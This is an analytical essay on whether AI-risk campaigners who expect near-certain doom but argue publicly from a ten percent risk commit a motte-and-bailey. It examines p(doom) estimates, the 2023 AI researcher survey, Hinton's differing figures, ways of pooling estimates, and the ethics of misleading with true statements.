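# The motte-and-bailey charge against advocates who expect AI doom but argue from a ten percent risk

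## The ten percent argument and the charge against it

Some campaigners on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence think it will almost certainly kill everyone if development continues on its present course. In public, some of them argue instead that even a ten percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, so governments should act now without first settling whether the true chance is ten percent or ninety. Critics call this a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker defends a modest claim when challenged, then goes back to acting on a bolder one as if the same defence supported it.

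The charge is partly about honesty and partly about logic. A speaker may hide nothing and still reason badly, or may reason well from a number but leave the audience with the wrong idea of what the speaker thinks.

### What p(doom) measures

People who work on AI risk state their estimates as "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains that some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Here, p(doom) means a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

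The estimates also differ in their time spans and conditions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, himself a sceptic, lists three figures from a public controversy in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave a chance of more than ten percent that humanity goes extinct within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It would make little sense to average these figures. Williams's figure applies only if nobody intervenes, so a person could accept it and still expect humanity to survive because they expect regulation or a slowdown.

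Estimates of p(doom) vary enormously, even allowing for differences in definition. Scribner reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts it at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any number a wild guess and thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, says 10 to 20 percent, but adds that anyone who gives such a figure is reporting a gut feeling. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises that survey as dividing the experts into those who see AI as a tool that people can control and have a low p(doom), and those who see it as an agent that people cannot control and have a high one.

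The popular label "doomer" covers two groups that matter for the charge, which makes it easy to lose track of who has claimed what. High-doom advocates campaign on AI risk and put the chance of catastrophe on the present course well above 50 percent. Moderate estimators, such as Hinton, take the risk seriously and put it at roughly 5 to 25 percent.

### The argument in steps

With its hidden parts written in, the ten percent argument goes like this:

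1. If AI development continues on its present course, the chance of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster is at least ten percent.
2. A ten percent chance of that outcome is too high to accept in return for what continued development offers.
3. Strong action, such as an international halt, would lower the chance by enough to repay its cost.
4. Therefore governments should take strong action now, whether or not the true chance is higher than ten percent.

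The third premise is easy to leave out, but the argument fails without it, because there is no reason to spend resources trying to reduce a danger that nobody can reduce.

Advocates usually support the second premise with a comparison to air travel. If the engineers who built an aeroplane told passengers that it had a one in ten chance of crashing and killing everyone on board, no sensible passenger would get on. Nobody would first ask the engineers to work out whether the real figure was one in ten or nine in ten.

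The comparison is effective partly because a passenger who stays on the ground misses only one trip. It does not show whether halting AI development would be as small a sacrifice. The engineers would also base their figure on test flights and crash records. There is no such record for AI, and Scribner says flatly that no scientific method exists for working out the odds.

The argument appeals to campaigners because it requires little of the listener. A measure worth taking at a ten percent risk is also worth taking at ninety, provided it works equally well in both cases. The argument is that the threshold probability for strong action, meaning the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the action is worth taking, is ten percent or less. Anyone whose estimate is above the threshold can agree, so high-doom advocates can use the argument without contradicting themselves, and people with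 moderate estimates can accept it without changing their minds about the odds.

The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, supports its call for a worldwide halt with other people's moderate estimates. It cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent and the 10 to 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. It also cites a survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a ten percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

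### Where the ten percent comes from

That survey is the main source for the idea that AI researchers put the risk at around ten percent. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 of them, a response rate of 15 percent.

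The researchers split respondents at random between three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause and the period.

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
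| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The often-quoted median of 5 percent and mean of 14.4 percent come from the hundred-year version of the question. The mean is nearly three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

The second version in the table describes a narrower event than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could end humanity. It should have drawn lower answers, but its median was twice as high. Either the mention of control made respondents think of a danger they had otherwise overlooked, or the answers shift with the wording. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this sort of problem and cite a related study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk almost six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

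The median answer was five percent on two of the three versions, and also on a broader question, put to nearly everyone, about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a ten percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey therefore supports the claim that many AI researchers put the risk at ten percent or more, but not the claim that AI researchers in general put it at ten percent.

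A common objection to the survey is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method answers this fairly well. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else. This largely answers the objection, but it does not show that AI researchers can forecast, and Grace and colleagues say that their respondents have no special skill at it.

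The survey is also out of date. In October 2023, respondents thought it would take 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Because the respondents underestimated the pace of progress by so much, their 2023 answers are a poor guide to what they think today.

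The 2023 survey remains the usual source for estimates of extinction risk, although there are newer surveys. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but was still describing the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Scribner reports a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent, but catastrophic harm is a much lower bar than extinction. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That finding concerns policy, and people can favour a slowdown whether they put the risk at 5 percent or 95 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the 2023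 survey with the views of an audience at Harvard, whose average estimate before the event was about 50 percent. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so their average is weak evidence of what other people think.

The ten percent figure has at least one other source. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the philosopher Toby Ord in 2020 put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI contributing roughly ten percentage points. The same work also cites a lower estimate from the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose users in March 2026 put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with about 3 points of it from AI. The first premise of the ten percent argument is therefore a respectable estimate, but not a safe minimum.

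### Mottes and baileys

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term "motte-and-bailey" in his 2005 paper *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, taking the image from a kind of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dank and unpleasant but very hard to capture. The bailey is the land around it, where people want to live but have only a ditch to protect them. The defenders withdraw to the tower under serious attack and move back out when the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is the claim a person wants to hold but can barely defend, and the motte is a duller claim they can defend easily.

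Shackel was criticizing postmodernist theorists, some of whom wrote as if reality itself were a social construction but, when pressed, said they had only meant people's beliefs about reality. The second claim is close to a truism, and all the excitement came from the first.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, gave the idea its popular form. Somebody makes a bold and controversial statement. When challenged, they retreat to an obvious one and claim they meant that all along. Once the challenger has gone, they return to the bold statement. In an example close to the present subject, believers in a technological "singularity" defended their certainty by defining the word as a time when technology becomes unimaginably different, which hardly anyone would dispute. The rest of the time, they used it to mean a specific scenario, an explosion in machine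 intelligence.

Shackel has since objected to the common habit of calling the motte-and-bailey a fallacy. His term describes a doctrine rather than a faulty argument, a body of claims that its adherents maintain by moving between the strong ones and the weak ones. Someone commits a fallacy when they offer reasons for the motte as if they were reasons for the bailey. A single sentence therefore cannot prove the charge in the ten percent case, because the pattern appears only across what a speaker says before, during and after a challenge. The two positions also need not belong to one person. Shackel thinks it fair to criticise adherents of a shared doctrine when some of them push the bold claim while others protect it by defending the modest one.

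### The charge at full strength

The charge is documented less often than its popularity in argument might suggest. No documented instance targets the ten percent figure itself, but there are two looser versions. One is Alexander's remark about the singularity, which predates the current debate and concerns a word whose meaning shifts. The other is a comment on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. The commenter objects that people conflate the claim that advanced AI could be dangerous with the claim that doom is likely. The commenter readily grants the first claim, because it needs hardly any evidence and one could say as much about aliens or large-scale human cloning, but argues that the second needs much stronger evidence.

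A critic could sharpen that complaint by applying it to the ten percent argument. A high-doom advocate thinks catastrophe is more than ninety percent likely and has a theory of why. The theory has contestable steps, and a sceptic starts to contest them. The advocate replies that they needn't agree on the theory, because surely the sceptic cannot rule out a ten percent risk, which is already far too high. Few honest people can rule it out, so the sceptic gives way. The advocate then returns to a programme that makes sense only if the theory is right, and dismisses safety research and gradual regulation as useless. Those measures might be a good answer to a ten percent risk, and look hopeless only to someone who already expects disaster. The advocate has avoided defending the argument for ninety percent, and the sceptic's concession now appears to support a policy that the sceptic never agreed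 to.

People who give moderate estimates of the risk strengthen the critic's case, because citing them can hide the theory behind a demand. When a call for a halt quotes Bengio and Amodei, the reader sees moderate estimates from eminent people, but the call may rest on someone else's theory.

A fair argument can look like a motte-and-bailey from outside, which makes the charge hard to establish. People often argue from premises weaker than the ones they hold. A lawyer may argue that the defendant owes damages even on the defendant's own account of the accident, and nobody concludes that the lawyer believes that account. A ten percent risk is also a strange motte. Shackel's motte is a claim too dull for opponents to bother attacking, while LeCun and Klainerman would both attack this one. And if the second and third premises hold, the ten percent claim is enough to support everything the advocate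 wants, so the advocate has no reason to return to the stronger claim.

Alexander notes that critics can make the opposite mistake, which he calls the weak man: attacking the least defensible view that anyone on the other side holds instead of the one under discussion. A critic who answers every mention of ten percent by refuting near-certainty makes this mistake. Alexander's remedy for both mistakes is to say exactly which claim is in dispute. A number helps more than a word like "singularity", as long as it refers to a specific event and period.

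A speaker can also be at fault without building any castle. Strategic understatement means giving a lower figure than one believes, or letting hearers infer one, because it persuades better. That is a failure of candour, and it becomes a motte-and-bailey only if the bolder claim goes on doing work that nobody has defended. For the full charge to stick against a particular advocate, four things have to be true:

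1. There is a gap between belief and statement. A moderate estimator who says ten percent and means it is just reporting a view.
2. The sentence hides the gap from the people who hear it. An advocate who says "I think it is over ninety, but ten would be enough" has hidden nothing.
3. The demand needs the higher figure. If a halt is worth its cost at ten percent, the modest claim supports it unaided.
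4. The advocate retreats to the modest claim when challenged, and later returns to the bolder one as if the defence had covered it. Coming back with fresh arguments for ninety percent does not count, since those arguments are open to attack like any others.

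## What the advocates believe and what they say in public

The first condition of the charge is that advocates say something different in public from what they believe. The best-known advocates who think doom is likely have said so in print and on camera, so their views are hardly private.

### The published estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that wants to stop the development of advanced AI. The New York Times profile *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) opens with the reporter's first meeting with Yudkowsky, who put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5 percent. His willingness to tell a reporter this suggests that he was not trying to hide his view.

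Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. The title gives no probability, but it clearly implies a high one. The two also collect other people's estimates in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website. The Hendrycks and Kokotajlo estimates below come from that page.

| Advocate | Date | Figure or wording |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Published September 2025 | 99.5 percent that AI would kill the reporter |
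| Nate Soares, MIRI | September 2025 | "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (no percentage) |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | "my p(doom) > 80%" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 2023 | "AI doom is 70% likely" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Reported by Scribner in 2026 | 99.99 percent |
| Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | April 2025 | More than 90 percent |

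Some of these figures are old, and people can revise their estimates quickly. Hendrycks added in 2023 that his had been about 20 percent two years earlier. A critic who compared his 2021 and 2023 estimates would find a large gap, but only because Hendrycks had changed his mind.

Kokotajlo went on to say that people who put the chance of doom below about 20 percent are "being very unreasonable". Because he has publicly criticized people who hold moderate estimates, it is hard to accuse him of retreating to one himself.

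Hinton once said that Yudkowsky put the risk of AI doom at 99.999 percent. The If Anyone Builds It website carries a correction, which describes that figure as "an insane degree of confidence". A 99.999 percent risk would leave humanity one chance in 100,000 of surviving, compared with one in 200 at 99.5 percent.

On the same web page, Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of the ten percent argument with an even lower number. They write that a 5 percent chance of killing every human being should cause extreme alarm and is far more than anyone would need to justify shutting down the whole field. The page is on the website of a book whose title states their own view, so anyone who looks them up will find both the 5 percent argument and their much higher expectation of doom. Someone who hears only the argument may not realize how likely they think doom is.

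Some people are reported to sound calmer in public than in private, but they work at the AI companies. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press to sound reasonable but express fear to him in private, according to *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This is one man's account, and it gives no names or numbers. Not everyone at Anthropic is so guarded, since Evan Hubinger published his estimate of more than ten percent under his own name. If Coxon is right, his account supports a charge of strategic understatement against some of the people building AI, but it is not evidence about the campaigners who want to stop them.

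### Hinton's two figures

The clearest documented gap between a personal view and a public figure belongs to a moderate estimator, Geoffrey Hinton.

In a June 2024 question session recorded by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Hinton said of the existential threat, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%" (about 38 minutes into the recording). He said he does not say so "because there are other people who think it's less". He gave 10 to 20 percent as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". He thought humanity had a good chance of surviving but would have to think very hard about how.

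Six months later, the Guardian reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) that Hinton saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades. Someone who knew only the first half of his June remark could fairly suspect him of hiding his real opinion. The second half shows that the lower figure is what he thinks after taking other people's views into account, rather than his own assessment of the arguments alone.

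A less charitable reading is that Hinton gave a lower figure because he didn't want to sound extreme, rather than because he doubted his own judgement. Only doubt would have changed what he believes on balance. His next sentence suggests doubt, because it describes how he reached the lower figure and not how an audience would take it. But he did not say which of the two figures he would act on.

Hinton's recent remarks make the lower figure look less like the result of a calculation. 凤凰网 reported that in September 2026 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him about the claim that AI had a more than ten percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. He replied that ten percent was not unreasonable and one percent would be silly, but that nobody really knew how to make such an estimate. The following month he answered Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had called the 10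 to 20 percent figure "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton said he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that he gave his own version of the aeroplane comparison, using a bus.

Hinton seems to use his public number as a rough way of saying "serious", chosen from a range he considers fair, rather than as a calculated average of his colleagues' estimates. He is still being sincere, but anyone judging the charge should not put much weight on the exact size of the gap between two such loose figures.

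Hinton gave two figures together, "more than 50 percent" and 10 to 20 percent, but people who quote him tend to give only one. The If Anyone Builds It website gives only the higher figure, though it labels it as his personal estimate. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, a published list that accompanies a video, also gives only the higher figure. News outlets usually give the lower one, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) does.

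### Own and pooled estimates

Hinton's higher figure is the probability he reaches from his own reading of the arguments. The lower one also gives weight to the views of informed people who disagree. In discussions of AI risk, people often call the first an "inside view" and the second an "all-things-considered" view.

Suppose that four well-informed people have studied the same arguments. Their own estimates are 95, 10, 5 and 2 percent, and the one at 95 is a campaigner. The simplest way to pool them is to take the plain average:

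(95 + 10 + 5 + 2) ÷ 4 = 28 percent

The campaigner alone contributes almost 24 of those 28 points. Another common method works with odds, meaning the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of avoiding it. The four estimates become odds of 19, 1/9, 1/19 and 1/49. The geometric mean comes from multiplying them together and taking the fourth root:

19 × 1/9 × 1/19 × 1/49 = 1/441, and the fourth root of 1/441 is about 0.218

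Odds of 0.218 correspond to a probability of 0.218 ÷ 1.218, or about 18 percent. This method treats 95 percent and 5 percent as equally extreme in opposite directions, so they cancel out, and the other two estimates lower the result.

The campaigner can sincerely say "95 percent" as their own estimate, or "18 percent" or "28 percent", depending on the pooling method, after allowing for the other three estimates. There is no agreed right way to pool them. A campaigner who gave their own judgement as much weight as the other three combined would reach about 50 percent by either method. The median of the four estimates is 7.5 percent.

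A pooled estimate of ten percent is harder to reach. The campaigner would have to weight their own opinion at about 14 percent with the geometric mean, or about 5 percent with the plain average, when an equal share would be 25 percent. Pooling can explain why someone whose own estimate is 95 percent honestly says "about twenty". If the same person says "about ten", they are either using something like the median or treating themselves as the least reliable member of the group.

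#### Whether to defer

Suppose two equally good accountants add up the same column of figures and get different totals. Each knows that one of them has made a mistake and has no special reason to think it was the other, so neither should insist on their own total just because it is theirs. The same reasoning supports pooling forecasts of AI catastrophe, which are far harder to get right than a sum. Informed people's estimates range from 2 to 95 percent, so at least one of them is badly wrong, yet all of them feel they have a convincing argument.

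But pooling opinions makes sense only when the other people have considered the question, and Field's survey gives reason to doubt that many machine-learning experts have. A campaigner has some reason to discount the opinion of someone who rejects an argument without having heard it. This can also become an excuse to ignore everyone outside a small group, and the people who know the arguments best often studied them because they already found them persuasive.

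People can also adjust an estimate wrongly without meaning to deceive anyone. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the writer's earlier attempt to estimate the risk by assigning probabilities to 11 claims. The result was about 37.5 percent, which seemed "far too high", so the writer lowered it to 3.38 percent to account for possible biases and factors the model had missed. The writer sincerely offered 3.38 percent as a considered view, but decided a year later that this method of adjustment had been "completely wrong". The adjustment was more for bias than for other people's opinions. Pooling opinions carries the same danger, because people who are uncomfortable with their own estimate can find a respectable reason to lower it.

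Perhaps the best reason not to publish pooled estimates alone is their effect on other people. If all four people in the example announced 18 percent, a fifth person would see perfect agreement among experts and might defer to it, without ever learning that one of the four held 95 percent, or why. A pooled estimate may be the better guide to what the person holding it should do, but each person's own estimate is more useful to an audience that wants to weigh the views for itself. Hinton did well by this standard in June 2024, when he gave both figures and explained the difference. Giving only the lower figure is less informative, though it isn't a lie.

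None of this helps the advocates in the table much, because pooling excuses a lower figure only if the speaker has really pooled, and their published statements show little sign of it. Kokotajlo plainly does not think he should move his estimate towards that of people who say ten percent. When Yudkowsky and Soares mention 5 percent, they mean a level of risk that would justify a shutdown, and do not offer it as their own estimate in any sense. Their defence against a charge of concealment has to be that they have made their real views public.

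### Other ways to hold two numbers

A person can also give very different figures because the figures answer different questions. Three differences account for much of the confusion.

#### If it is built, or overall

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional claim about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It leaves open whether anyone will. Someone might think that superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of being built and, if built, a 95 percent chance of causing catastrophe. If they think AI poses no such danger otherwise, their overall estimate is 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5 percent. They can quote either 95 or 47.5 percent without contradicting themselves.

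This explanation also has limits, because a speaker can only get from 95 percent down to ten by thinking that superintelligence has about a one in ten chance of being built. Few people who campaign for an emergency halt believe that, unless they are very optimistic that the campaign will succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object to single p(doom) figures, because one number can't show whether a person thinks the catastrophe is preventable. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they distinguish people who think the world mostly cannot prevent it from people who think the world can but won't. Two people might both say 80 percent. The first expects the same risk whatever governments do. The second puts the risk at 95 percent without a treaty and 5 percent with one, and gives a treaty one chance in six. Both report their estimates accurately, but only the second has much reason to campaign. Yudkowsky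 and Soares worry that if listeners assume everyone with a high number thinks prevention is mostly impossible, the resulting despair could help cause the catastrophe.

#### Extinction, or loss of control

Estimates of doom that include disempowerment, in which people survive but AI systems permanently decide what happens to them, can be much higher than estimates of extinction alone. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave separate figures in 2023, which the If Anyone Builds It website reproduces. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period at 46 percent. If the two figures were quoted in different places, they would look like evidence of double-dealing to anyone who didn't notice that they measure different outcomes.

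The ambiguity of "doom" can produce a real motte-and-bailey, but one that exaggerates the danger. *Levels of Doom*, an essay on LessWrong, describes someone who is worried about extinction but argues about "existential risk", which also includes disempowerment. The broader claim is easier to defend because more outcomes count towards it. If the speaker defends a 46 percent chance of a ruined future and then talks as if that were the chance that everyone will die, they overstate the chance of extinction by 26 percentage points. The essay also notes that many people already feel fairly powerless and are content enough, so they may not regard disempowerment as doom.

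#### This decade, or ever

Time spans matter at least as much. Suppose the risk of extinction is ten percent per decade for as long as humanity survives. The chance of extinction is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, within thirty years and about 65 percent within a century. The assumption of a constant risk is crude, since the danger may be concentrated in the years when superintelligence first arrives, but it shows how a speaker could give the risk over a decade as "ten percent" and over a century as "about two in three" without changing their view.

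Hinton's public estimates have shifted in this way. In December 2024 he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within thirty years. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within twenty years. The percentage hardly changed, but on the same crude assumption the risk per decade rose from between 3.5 and 7 percent to more than 10 percent. The two estimates also cover slightly different events, since a catastrophe need not kill everyone.

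Together, these differences can produce a large gap between two estimates. Imagine an advocate who sees a 95 percent chance that superintelligence would escape human control if someone built it, a 50 percent chance that someone will build it this decade, and a 40 percent chance that losing control would soon kill everyone. Their estimate of extinction this decade is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 19 percent. An opponent could present the 95 percent as the private belief and the 19 percent as the public front, although the second figure is calculated from the first.

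Some people have a range in mind instead of a single number. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed in 2023 with an interviewer whose guess at the risk was between 10 and 90 percent. If Leike said "at least ten percent" in public, he would be quoting the bottom of his range. He would be cautious and perhaps not very informative, but he would not be hiding a belief that the risk is 90 percent.

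### What to ask before alleging concealment

A judge who finds two figures from the same person should first check that they answer the same question:

- What event does each figure describe: the death of everyone, the death of most people, or a permanent loss of control?
- By what date?
- Does the figure assume that someone builds superintelligence, or that governments do nothing to prevent it?
- Is it the speaker's own estimate or a pooled one, and if it is pooled, whose opinions count and for how much?
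- When did the speaker give it, and have they changed their mind since?
- Did the speaker offer the lower figure as an estimate at all, or only as a level of risk that would be enough to justify action?

If the figures still conflict, anyone judging the charge should check where the higher one appeared and what the speaker says when asked for it. An advocate who replies "over ninety, as I wrote in my book" may have left an audience with the wrong impression, but is not hiding their estimate. The accusation is much stronger against someone who says "ten percent" when asked directly for their own estimate and, in the same month, tells colleagues that the chance of the same event over the same period is ninety percent.

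## When a ten percent sentence is honest and when it misleads

Most high-doom advocates have published their estimates, but many people who hear them argue from a ten percent risk have never read them. Whether these listeners get a false impression depends on the speaker's exact words and the question the speaker is answering.

Suppose that Ruth, a campaigner, thinks there is a 95 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction if development continues on its present course. She reached this figure from her own reading of the arguments. Talking to someone who knows nothing about her, she could use any of these sentences:

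1. "Even if you think it is only ten percent, that is too high."
2. "Surveyed researchers say about ten percent."
3. "There is at least a ten percent chance."
4. "Taking everyone's view into account, it is ten percent."
5. "I think it is ten percent."

### What listeners infer from a low number

In his 1967 lectures, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words literally mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful, so they work out why the speaker chose those words over others. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. When a speaker gives less than a listener could use, the listener infers that the speaker has nothing more to give. Grice called this kind of inference an implicature.

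If a mechanic knows that a repair will cost £950 and tells the customer it will cost "at least £100", the statement is true, but the customer will have good reason to complain when the bill arrives. The customer knew from "at least" that the price could be higher, but assumed that a mechanic who knew of a higher minimum would have mentioned it, and so took £100 to be a real possibility.

"At least ten percent" works the same way. A plain "ten percent" suggests a figure close to ten, while adding "at least" suggests that the speaker is unsure how much higher the figure is and thinks it could be as low as ten. Many listeners will also conclude that it is probably not much more than ten, since people tend to choose a minimum near their real estimate. That conclusion is less secure, but even without it Ruth's listener is wrong about her view, because she does not think the figure could easily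 be ten.

A speaker can cancel an implicature. Someone can say "At least ten percent, and I think far more" without contradiction, and no listener will think the speaker's estimate is near ten percent.

The inference also depends on what the conversation is for. If a dam has to close whenever its risk of failure exceeds one in ten, an inspector who reports "more than one in ten" has told the operators everything they need, and they have no reason to assume that the risk is only just over the limit. Ruth could likewise argue that if ten percent is enough to justify a halt, she doesn't need to mention the other 85 points. This is a good defence in front of a committee that has already agreed on a threshold. It is weaker in a radio interview, where the audience also wants to know how bad the speaker thinks things are.

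### The five sentences

#### "Even if you think it is only ten percent, that is too high"

Ruth makes a conditional claim, that a ten percent risk would be unacceptable, and she believes it. The word "you" attributes the number to the listener, and "only" suggests that her own is higher. She doesn't say whether it is 15 or 95, but an attentive listener will know to ask. The sentence is honest as long as she answers when asked. It would mislead if she added something like "as most of us do" after "ten percent".

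#### "Surveyed researchers say about ten percent"

Here Ruth makes a claim about other people, and it is not quite accurate, because the median answer in the AI Impacts survey was usually five percent.

Even with the numbers corrected, Ruth implies that she considers the researchers' answers good evidence about the risk, because people who quote an authority they think is badly wrong usually say so. The sentence is fine in a briefing on the range of expert opinion, but if she uses it to answer "How likely is it?", she invites the listener to believe a figure she rejects.

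#### "There is at least a ten percent chance"

Ruth believes this too, since 95 is more than ten. But she is now speaking for herself, and the listener can't tell from the sentence that she has a different estimate. That makes it the most misleading of the strictly true sentences. The same words would be a fair summary from someone whose honest range runs from 10 to 90 percent.

#### "Taking everyone's view into account, it is ten percent"

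This is a claim about a pooled estimate, so it is true if Ruth has pooled her estimate with other people's. But a listener may not realize that she also has an estimate of her own. Hinton avoided that problem by giving both his pooled estimate and his own.

A good check on the ten percent sentence is the number the advocate uses to make decisions. If she plans her savings and career around a 95 percent chance of extinction, ten percent is not her considered view, and the sentence is false.

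#### "I think it is ten percent"

From Ruth, this is a lie, though a moderate estimator could say the same thing truthfully.

### Whether misleading is any better than lying

If "I think it is ten percent" is a lie and "there is at least a ten percent chance" is true, Ruth might feel that she behaves better by saying the second. Maitra (2013) notes in *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, a review of a book by the philosopher Jennifer Saul, that lying is commonly thought worse than misleading, though Saul disagrees.

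Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to them if everything else is equal, so outside a few special contexts, a person who feels they must deceive might as well lie. In one of Saul's examples, a woman on her deathbed asks how her son is. Her doctor saw him in good health the day before but has since learned of his death. "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" is true. Many people feel the second answer is better, but it leaves the woman with the same false belief, as the doctor intended.

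*Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts this view with that of Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher who thinks lying is wrong in a way that misleading is not. She argues that people need a reliable way to tell each other what they believe, and that a liar directly abuses it. Other defenders of the distinction accept that it can become trivial when the stakes are high. For example, someone trying to get a person with a fatal peanut allergy to eat peanut oil does much the same wrong whether they lie about the ingredients or only mislead.

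On Saul's view, Ruth gets no credit for saying "at least ten percent" to make listeners underestimate her view. On Shiffrin's she gets some, but either way she has set out to deceive them. Both arguments are about deliberate deception, so neither applies to an advocate who carelessly says "at least ten percent" out of habit, without thinking about what listeners will infer.

Treating literal truth as the whole of honesty is also risky in practice. The forum essay *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful Than One Might Initially Think* suggests that people who forbid themselves to lie, but still have strong reasons to deceive, may become good at deceiving with true statements. The techniques it lists include false implicatures and motte-and-baileys.

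### Experiments on misleading with the truth

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) tested how people react to this kind of deception. In *Artful Paltering*, they call it paltering, which means actively using true statements to create a false impression. This makes it different from both lying and merely keeping quiet.

In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial building than for housing. The students knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and their instructions prompted them to ask whether the buyer planned a commercial development. Every buyer planned one, but only some admitted it. Others lied, and others paltered (misled with a true statement) by replying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." Each student then wrote down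 the lowest price they would accept, and afterwards learned the buyer's actual plan.

| What the buyer did | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering deceived the sellers almost as well as lying did. They rated palterers a little more honest than liars, but the difference could easily be due to chance in such a small experiment.

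People who palter, or mislead with true statements, judge themselves less harshly than the people they mislead do. In an online experiment, 258 participants imagined either selling or buying a used car that had twice failed to start. When asked about engine problems, the seller replied that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather the week before. On a seven-point scale of ethical conduct, participants who imagined selling the car rated the seller 3.4, while those who imagined buying it rated the seller 2.5. The gap was wider in a live online negotiation over land. The researchers told some buyers to palter. Those buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, and the sellers they had dealt with rated it at 2.8. An advocate who feels that "at least ten percent" must be honest because it is true may be making the same misjudgement.

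People will even give up money to palter instead of lying. In another experiment, 550 participants had to choose between telling a buyer the truth about a car, with a 30 percent chance of a sale, and misleading the buyer. When the misleading answer was a lie with an 80 percent chance of a sale, 55 percent of participants chose it. When it was a palter with only a 60 percent chance, 71 percent chose it.

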